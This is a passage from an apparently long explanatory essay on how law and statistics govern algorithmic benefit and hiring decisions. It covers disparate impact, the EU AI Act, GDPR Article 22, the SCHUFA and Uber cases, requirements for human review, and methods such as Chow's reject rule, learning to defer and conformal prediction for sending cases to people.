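The four-fifths rule is part of the law on *disparate impact*, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements were poor proxies for the ability to do the job, and the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful.

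Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The statute does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so it sets only a standard for the measure itself.

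In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department put the order into practice that December by removing disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many courts, hospitals and benefit offices. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those provisions since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so they depended on the government to enforce them.

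The department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion for the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to get acceptable statistics. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The 50 extra flags in Group B suggest that this concern about incentives has some basis.

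The legal conclusion is much more disputed. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have replied that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined. The majority left disparate-impact law in place and held that an employer may discard a test on racial grounds only if it has strong evidence that it would be liable for keeping the test.

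An employer may also be able to reduce a disparity without a quota. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research on *model multiplicity*, the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which produce smaller gaps between groups. An employer could choose one of those. However, the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral-looking choice as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That position is hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, under which an employer can lose a lawsuit for refusing an alternative that causes less disparity.

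The most important part of the dispute for default metrics is who has to justify them. Under the guidelines, an employer whose measure has an adverse impact needs evidence that the measure works. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that tests and background checks are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It would also require the worker to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, which would be difficult for a worker who has never seen the employer's data.

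The opinion does not change the statute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) explains that disparate-impact liability will remain unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions. Workers can still sue, and states including California and New Jersey have passed or proposed rules on testing AI hiring tools for discrimination.

Federal agencies are withdrawing their guidance on adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to assess adverse impact in software that selects workers, but the agency removed it from its website in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), though federal agencies must still use job-related selection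 procedures. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* said the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

An American in Varga's position has less protection than a job applicant. Title VII does not cover benefit claims, and the Constitution prohibits intentional discrimination but not unequal effects alone. If the agency's model flagged her group more often, she would probably need a state law, another federal agency's rules or proof of intent to challenge it.

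### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates accuracy directly. Its strictest duties for systems already on the market cover "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits and assessing whether someone is likely to commit a crime. The EU is phasing in these duties later than the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure and names no metric. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must state the accuracy level and the metrics it used in the system's instructions. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The provider must also explain in its technical documentation why those metrics are appropriate.

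The provider therefore makes the first choice of metrics, but others can influence it. The European Commission must encourage common benchmarks, and a provider that follows official European technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. A benefit office can also ask for different metrics before it signs a contract, but if it does not, it will probably receive the ones the supplier preferred.

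The word "accuracy" is vague enough to allow a flattering choice of number. In the benefit example, the model classifies 1,700 of the 2,000 claims correctly, or 85 per cent. A model that flagged nobody would still be right 70 per cent of the time, but would catch no wrong claims. Neither figure shows that the false-positive rates differ between the groups.

A good accuracy figure also doesn't show that the system is predicting the right thing. The supplier of the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost could truthfully have declared it accurate, because it did predict cost well. Article 10 addresses this problem more directly by requiring providers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The hospital algorithm's supplier would have had to write down its assumption that spending represented medical need, and a regulator or doctor could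 then have objected. How useful this requirement is will depend on who reads the stated assumptions and whether they can make the provider change what the system predicts.

### Who should choose?

The argument for having legislatures choose the measure is that it can determine who is harmed by mistakes. No calculation can show whether people in Group A should accept more false suspensions so that a flag means the same thing in both groups. Schmidt and Scott (2021) note in *Regulatory discretion* that discretion moves decisions from elected legislators to departments, agencies and front-line staff, and can lead to the rules being applied less uniformly. Voters can remove legislators but will probably never learn which data scientist chose the target.

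Kentucky's legislature made this kind of choice in public when it recommended lenient bail for far more defendants than had been receiving it from judges. An agency's statisticians could have estimated the effects of different cutoffs, but they had no authority to decide that the state should jail fewer people.

If everything is left to individual judges, the result can depend on which judge is working that day, even though a word like "danger" gives everyone the same legal standard. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites research in New York City that found the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

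Experts are better placed than legislatures to set a measure that needs frequent correction. Schmidt and Scott observe that a legislature cannot always specify detailed requirements efficiently in advance, which is one reason many regulatory laws state principles instead. The researchers and the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could test a new target and greatly reduce the bias without new legislation. If a statute had required hospitals to rank patients by cost, it would have had to be amended before hospitals could use the better version.

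Legislators can also write a law that sounds fair but that almost no useful model could satisfy, such as one requiring equal precision, equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates for groups with different base rates. Fixing one step of a decision tightly may also just move the discretion to another step. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that sentencing guidelines, which American states introduced in the 1970s partly to make judges more consistent, may have shifted power to prosecutors, who choose the charges. Similarly, if a legislature fixed Varga's threshold at 30, managers could still change how many people crossed it by asking the data scientists to retrain the model.

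The argument for expertise is weaker when the expert is a supplier, which has a product to sell and may know a lot about prediction but very little about hardship. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame many failures of algorithms in criminal justice on poor design choices, and argue that existing regulation gives builders and buyers little incentive to make better ones. Williams accepts that designers can make purely technical choices but wants public authorities to make the policy decisions, even if they have to get involved in a system's design before buying it.

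Her distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because many policy decisions look technical. The managers at Varga's agency treated the threshold as a question of workload, but it also determined how many people with correct claims would lose their payments.

The legislature could decide what the measure should capture and which mistakes are worse, then leave the rest to experts, who would publish their tests. It could specify in statute how many wrongful suspensions the public should accept to prevent one overpayment, which would give statisticians most of what they need to calculate a threshold. Legislators might be reluctant to set such a number because any family that lost its payment by mistake could cite it against them.

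## When does the law require a person to decide or review?

Legislators who do not want to set an acceptable number of wrongful suspensions can require a person to take part in the decision. Different events trigger that requirement. Ines Varga's claim, in which software proposed suspending her payment and Tom Reyes confirmed it, would meet some triggers more clearly than others.

| Trigger | Does Varga's claim meet it? |
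|---|---|
| A machine alone makes the decision | Only if Reyes's confirmation was a formality |
| The decision relies mainly on a machine's output | Probably, if Reyes almost always follows the score |
| The software has a high-risk use | Yes, because it helps decide who gets public benefits |
| The result is bad for the person | Yes, because her payment stopped |
| The person affected asks for a review | Yes, but only once she knows that she can ask |

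The duties also depend on the law. A person may have to make the decision, be able to stop the software, hear from the claimant, or review the case afterwards.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing.

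Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or "similarly significant" effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Automated processing includes simple arithmetic as well as learned models, so both Varga's income test and her risk score would count.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to public bodies, because a parliament could use it to let a benefit agency suspend payments without human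 involvement beforehand.

### What makes a person's part meaningful?

Under 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone just to click "confirm", because human involvement must be more than a token review.

Regulators have since tried to specify what else human involvement requires. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 goes further than the criteria from Britain's ICO by requiring assessors to actually overrule the system when a case warrants it. California's privacy regulations require the person involved to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. These regulations apply to businesses, not public agencies, and their duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027.

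Reyes has the authority, since he can change "suspend" to "pay". He would probably fail on the other points. His screen shows a red bar but does not show that irregular pay raised the score. If he must confirm four hundred recommendations in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the payslips.

Organisations can misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

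The trigger also creates an odd incentive. Varga can contest the decision as automated if Reyes barely looks at the file, but not if he spends ten minutes on it and still relies heavily on the score, even though the score may have mattered just as much.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

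The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, possibly nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the bank would not usually know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty under Article 22.

If a separate data company calculated Varga's score and the benefit agency nearly always acted on it, the company would have made an automated decision about her, even though an agency official signed the letter. When a single agency both calculates the score and acts on it, the rule against token reviews has a similar effect, because an official's signature alone doesn't stop the decision from counting as automated.

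The court did not say how often an organisation must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An acceptance rate alone can't settle the question, because a court would also need to know what officials did before they agreed with the score. This is true even of the Polish job centres, which look like a clear case because clerks almost never changed the software's results.

A second ruling, in February 2025, requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data. If they want to withhold something as a trade secret, they must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

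### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as what looked like a needless detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal.

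The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human-rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations.

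Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure would make the fine look large for the number of drivers permanently removed, but it does not cover temporary suspensions. If a person reviewed a driver's file only after the software had blocked the account, the driver had already lost income.

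Uber appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found almost 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or faced a legal challenge.

Even if the fine stands, it will do little to clarify what counts as meaningful involvement, because the authority found no involvement at all. A company that employed someone to approve 400 deactivations a day would present a harder case. The rule may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposed text would allow such decisions even if a person could have made the same decision.

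### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement depends instead on whether a system is high-risk. Article 14 applies even when an official makes the final decision, so an agency could not avoid it by citing Reyes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but it does not require a person to decide each case. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

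Even under these duties, Varga's caseworker might never open her file. A working "stop" button and a training course on automation bias would help the agency comply, but the Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

For software that identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. South Wales Police had a similar safeguard in *Bridges*, but the Court of Appeal did not accept that it showed the software was unbiased.

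The Act also covers less software than the GDPR, because its definition of AI generally leaves out programs that only apply rules written by people. Varga's learned risk score would fall under Article 14, but the income test and arithmetic like Robodebt's probably would not.

Article 14 does not yet apply to benefit systems. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendments took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the listed high-risk uses. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. Until Article 14 applies, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in benefit decisions.

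### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR's text after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions solely by machine without needing one of the GDPR's exceptions. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, and these limits could affect many disability claims.

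In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the organisation to provide safeguards by giving people information about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review now has two roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and an organisation may also have to provide it afterwards.

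The main change is when a person must be involved. Under the EU rule, an agency without a suitable law, contract or consent must involve a person before it stops Varga's payment. The British rule lets the agency stop the payment in November and have someone review the case after she complains, by which time she may have missed her rent.

Also, a right that depends on a request helps only the people who make one. In a survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention. People who struggle with official letters may be the least likely to ask and the most likely to need the money.

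Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial focus had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported. That is too strong if organisations take the new safeguards seriously, but it would be closer to the truth if the people who intervene only look at the same score again.

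### What must an official find out before deciding?

Article 22C does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if software strongly influenced the result. A case about grammar schools may then offer another argument under English public law.

In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools, which the newly elected council wanted to keep. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection process without the teachers.

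Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty also applies to officials who rely on AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

In Varga's case, the most useful question would be how often the software is wrong. In the earlier example, it flagged 150 claims, 90 of which were correct. Without knowing this, an agency could hardly judge how much a flag should count against her. The agency might also ask whether anyone had tested the model on people with irregular shifts. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making*, a law firm's guide for councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain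 where important inputs came from or how good they are.

However, the duty is hard to enforce. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. To win, a claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not just that another inquiry would have been sensible. A 2019 immigration case helps claimants somewhat, because the Court of Appeal said that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion. A statute under which the agency "may" suspend payment probably gives it a good deal of discretion.

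The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough for AI. He suggests that courts should look more closely when a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, since information about a system's reliability becomes essential once an authority relies on it heavily. This keeps the law simpler but leaves a lot to the judge, because judges might disagree about whether an error rate is essential or merely useful.

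Even if Varga won, a court would usually send the case back to the agency for a new decision. The agency could study the software, conclude that it was reliable enough and suspend her payment again.

### Proposals from Britain's human-rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, recommended a broader approach on 14 September 2026. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the current law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for other uses.

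The committee also thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. Under that principle, a supplier that chose overpayments as the target for Varga's score could be held responsible for that choice. At present her complaint is against the agency, which may know little about how the supplier chose the target.

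These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond.

### Rules in the United States and Canada

The most important American rule for benefit claimants comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court held that New York had to offer people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. The decision-maker had to be impartial and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

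The loss of the payment triggers this duty, whether software or a clerk proposed stopping it. Varga would therefore not have to show that Reyes had rubber-stamped a score. But the rule does not protect every claimant. In 1976 the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a hearing.

In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had to arrange human oversight for such systems and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review. Unlike Article 22, these requirements can apply even if an official plays a real part in the decision. But the memo covers federal agencies, whereas states run many American benefit programmes.

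State laws tend to cover particular uses. Washington lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, so it would not help a benefit claimant.

Canada's directive on automated decisions, first issued in 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the lower two, software can decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, people must be able to intervene during the process and a person must make the final decision. This directs staff time to the cases with the most serious consequences, but the level applies to the whole system, so even a simple claim in a high-impact programme needs a human decision, and software may decide an unusual claim in a low-impact programme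 alone. Some tax and travel laws instead specify which individual cases a person must handle.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

These laws assume that people can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that most research does not support that assumption. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American criminal risk tools and the Allegheny child-welfare tool. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest required meaningful human input.

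He thinks people can't reliably do what any of these approaches requires. The Allegheny hotline workers are only a partial exception, since they caught some wrong scores but missed many others.

Green's larger worry is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt when lawmakers believe in the safeguard but it does not work. An agency can answer criticism of such a system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without fixing the system's faults.

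It can also shift the blame to the reviewer. If Varga's suspension becomes a scandal, the agency can say that Reyes should have noticed the mistake, and the supplier can say that it only provided a recommendation. Reyes did confirm the suspension, but he had about 72 seconds and did not choose the threshold. His official job is to catch the software's errors, so he can hardly blame the recommendation when he misses one.

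Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, explains that lawmakers find human oversight attractive because it is easy to put into practice and to observe, since an inspector can check that a person is there. She warns that it could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

She also argues that human decision-makers, besides correcting errors, use discretion to adapt general rules to particular circumstances and let people feel heard. She cites the suggestion that seemingly inefficient delays and pauses in court procedure may give judges time to think. Reyes, by contrast, never speaks to Varga, and the agency bought the software to eliminate pauses.

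### Justifying a system before using it

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that any planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish the justification and wait for public review and approval. He says agencies should not use a system that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task, even if a person checks every case. He would not ban all government algorithms or simply abolish human oversight, which would leave the software to decide alone.

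This would make the choice of measure public much earlier. Varga's agency would have to justify using last month's gross pay to judge whether someone could meet essential living costs, and a tenants' group could reply that this measure ignored rent. The agency would also have to test whether caseworkers with 72 seconds per file could spot a wrong recommendation. If they could not, it would need to give them more time or drop the system.

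Under the proposal, testing and public review could take months, and a small council might not have the staff to do them well. An agency might also delay correcting a bad model if every change needed new approval. Public approval would not guarantee a good measure either. The Australian government adopted Robodebt as part of its budget, but the scheme still used an annual average to work out a fortnightly benefit. A written justification might have helped more, because someone would have had to defend that method.

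Approval in advance also can't deal with every case. A model might work well for most claimants and fail for someone whose employer reports her pay late, so she would still need a person who could correct the error.

### Testing whether a review is real

The best reply to Green and Koulu is that the law can demand more than a person's presence. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the human-rights committee as saying that a human in the loop "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view.

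A regulator or court could check much of this from an agency's records:

- **Authority:** Can Reyes reject a recommendation on his own, or does he need a supervisor's approval that he would not need to accept it?
- **Information:** Did his screen show why the software flagged Varga, and could he open her payslips?
- **Independence:** Did he record his own view before he saw the recommendation?

The answers would also make it harder to blame the wrong person. If the records showed that Reyes had no time and could not see the reasons for the score, the fault would lie with the managers who designed his job.

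How often reviewers disagree with the system is a less convincing test. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests that they should disagree often enough to show that they really can. A complete absence of overrides is suspicious, but a minimum rate would encourage staff to override good recommendations, and two offices with the same rate can have very different results.

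Crick also cites Crootof and colleagues (2023), who point out that people can have several roles in an automated process, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility or slowing things down. Green mainly tests whether they correct errors. A reviewer who was no better than the software at predicting overpayments might still be worth having if she listened to Varga and explained the decision. The agency should then say that this is her job, and not count her as a check on accuracy.

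Authority, information and independence are not enough when the purpose of review is to correct errors. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority and knew things about defendants that the algorithm did not, yet most probably did worse than it did. An agency therefore also needs the evidence Green asks for, from trials with its own staff and cases.

A genuine review of each case may also leave the measure unchanged. Uber could comply with Article 22 by having a well-informed person consider each driver with low ratings before deactivating the account, but customer ratings would still determine which drivers that person looked at.

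## Which cases should be sent to a person?

Tom Reyes has about 72 seconds for each file because the software sends him four hundred a day. If it sent him a hundred, he would have almost five minutes for each, which is long enough to read some payslips. The agency would then need a good way to choose which hundred to send him.

### Weighing a mistake against a review

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant is ineligible. If the agency refuses the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claimant is eligible, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. If it pays, it makes a mistake only when the claimant is ineligible. With *R* for the harm of a wrongful refusal and *S* for the harm of a wrongful payment, the expected costs are

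refusing: (1 − *p*) × *R*

paying: *p* × *S*.

Suppose the monthly supplement is worth 400, so a wrongful payment costs the public 400. A wrongful refusal costs an eligible claimant the same amount and may also lead to late rent and expensive borrowing, so the agency puts the harm at 1,000. If nobody can review the claim and *p* is the probability that the claimant is ineligible, refusing has the lower expected loss when 400*p* is more than 1,000(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 1,000 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.714.

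The agency can also have a person review the case. If a review costs 60 in staff time, it is worthwhile when paying and refusing both have an expected cost above 60. Paying has an expected cost above 60 when *p* is above 0.15, and refusing does when *p* is below 0.94. The agency should therefore pay automatically below 0.15, refuse automatically above 0.94 and escalate the cases in between.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If their errors add an average of 40 in harm per case, the full cost of a review is 100, and the range for escalation shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.90. For any full cost *c*, the agency should escalate when

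*c* ÷ *S* < *p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *R*.

| *p* | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | Best choice without review | Best choice if a review costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 900 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.34 | 136 | 660 | Pay | Review |
| 0.75 | 300 | 250 | Refuse | Review |
| 0.95 | 380 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

Ines Varga's score was 34 per cent, and the software proposed suspending her payment. If that score is a fair estimate of *p*, someone should review her claim properly instead, and if nobody has time, the agency should pay her.

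Suspending everyone who scores 30 or more, without a real review, would minimize harm only if a wrongful suspension were less than half as harmful as a wrongful payment (0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43). A suspension is easier to undo than a refusal, so a lower figure might be defensible. But the managers chose 30 to match the number of staff and never compared the harms.

### Who decides how bad a mistake is?

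The formula needs values for *R* and *S*, and different values give very different instructions. In each row below, a review costs 100.

| Harm of wrongful refusal | Harm of wrongful payment | Without review, refuse above | With review, escalate between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.25 and 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.83 | 0.25 and 0.95 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.05 and 0.90 |

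An official who worries about fraud might prefer the last row because they think each wrongful payment encourages others to try. A tenants' group might prefer the second. Research can help with part of this disagreement, for example by measuring how many refused families fall behind on rent or how much overpaid money the agency gets back. It can't settle how much a missed rent payment matters compared with a loss of public money.

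Setting the harm of a wrongful refusal at 1,000 and that of a wrongful payment at 400 means accepting two wrongful refusals to prevent five wrongful payments. A legislature could set such a ratio; otherwise, whoever enters the numbers into the software sets it.

The agency also has to choose whether to use the same value of *R* for everyone. A refusal may harm a claimant who has had an eviction notice far more than one with savings. The agency could use a higher value for people close to eviction, but it would have to start collecting information about rent, which its income test doesn't use. A single range may also send one group to review more often than another, which would raise the same conflicts between fairness measures as any other threshold.

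People can also disagree about which burdens of a review to count. An agency may count its own staff time but overlook the afternoon a claimant spends finding payslips, or the weeks she waits without money.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer came from work on machines that read printed text. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a smudged character instead of guessing. In 1970 he analysed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

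Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to each error and *d* to each rejection. The machine calculates the probability of each possible answer for a character and gives the most likely one if its probability is at least 1 − *d*. Otherwise, it rejects the character and leaves it for a person.

For example, if a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and rejecting has a loss *d* of 0.2, the machine guesses only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.8. Suppose a smudged character has a 0.70 probability of being the letter O, 0.25 of being a zero and 0.05 of being a Q. Guessing O has an expected loss of 0.30 and rejecting has a loss of 0.20, so the machine rejects the character.

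The rule for benefit claims is Chow's rule with two possible answers and unequal harms. Both rules assume that the probabilities are correct and that the expected loss from a review is the same for every case. The second assumption is reasonable for a clerk reading smudged letters, but benefit reviewers may be much better at some claims than others.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer*, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the reviewer's ability into account. The agency needs past claims for which it knows the claimant's details, what a reviewer decided and what the right answer was. The software uses these claims to learn a model that predicts the right answer and a second function that chooses whether the model or a person should decide.

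The software trains the model and the second function together. When the function keeps a claim, the training procedure adds the model's error to a total penalty. When the function passes the claim on, the procedure adds the reviewer's error plus the cost of the reviewer's time. To reduce the total, the function has to pass on the claims where a person does better than the model by enough to justify that cost. The model can meanwhile specialise in the claims that the function keeps.

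Suppose two claims each have a *p* of 0.5, so that paying is the automatic choice with the lower expected cost, 200. One claimant is an employee with payslips, and reviewers' errors on such claims add 20 in harm. The expected cost of a review is 60 + 20 = 80, so the software should send that claim to a reviewer. The other claimant is self-employed with incomplete accounts, and reviewers' errors on such claims add 180. The expected cost of a review is then 240, so it is better for the agency to pay automatically. A rule that used the average harm from reviewers' errors, 40, for both claims would have escalated both.

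Public bodies often lack the right answers that this method needs, because of the selective-outcome problem. The software also relies on reviewers performing as they did in the past, which they may not do, because the software changes their work. If it decides all the easy claims, reviewers spend their whole day on hard ones. If they see its recommendation before they decide, they may start to make the same mistakes it does.

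### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. The simplest version works like this:

1. The agency sets aside 99 past claims that the model has not learned from and whose right answers it knows.
2. For each claim, it calculates a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the claimant was eligible and the model put that at 0.7, the score is 0.3.
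3. It chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10 per cent, sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.62.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every answer whose strangeness would be 0.62 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.38.

The software acts on the answer if only one remains, and sends the claim to a person if both "eligible" and "ineligible" remain. With these numbers, a person would see the claims with *p* between 0.38 and 0.62. Varga's score of 0.34 leaves only "eligible", so the software would pay her.

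The guarantee holds because, if the new claim comes from the same population as the 99, its strangeness score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The score has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the right answer stays in the set. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, though a poor model will leave both answers in the set more often.

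The 90 per cent is an average over all claims, so accuracy can be lower on the automated ones. Suppose the software handles 1,000 claims and keeps both answers for 400 of them. Those 400 sets can't miss the right answer. If the overall error rate is 10 per cent, all 100 errors fall among the 600 claims that the software decides alone, so it gets one in six of them wrong.

The basic method also gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. An agency can correct this by running the procedure separately on past eligible and ineligible claimants. It could then, for instance, limit the share of eligible claimants who have "eligible" struck out to an average of 2 per cent.

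### When the probabilities or the staffing are wrong

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that one in ten claimants with a *p* of 0.10 is ineligible. Overconfident models give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, where the cost rule does not send cases to a person.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 claimants a *p* of 0.95, but only 80 per cent of them are ineligible. The agency expects to refuse 50 eligible people and instead refuses 200. The expected harm per claim is 200, twice the cost of a review, but nobody reviews these claims because *p* is so high.

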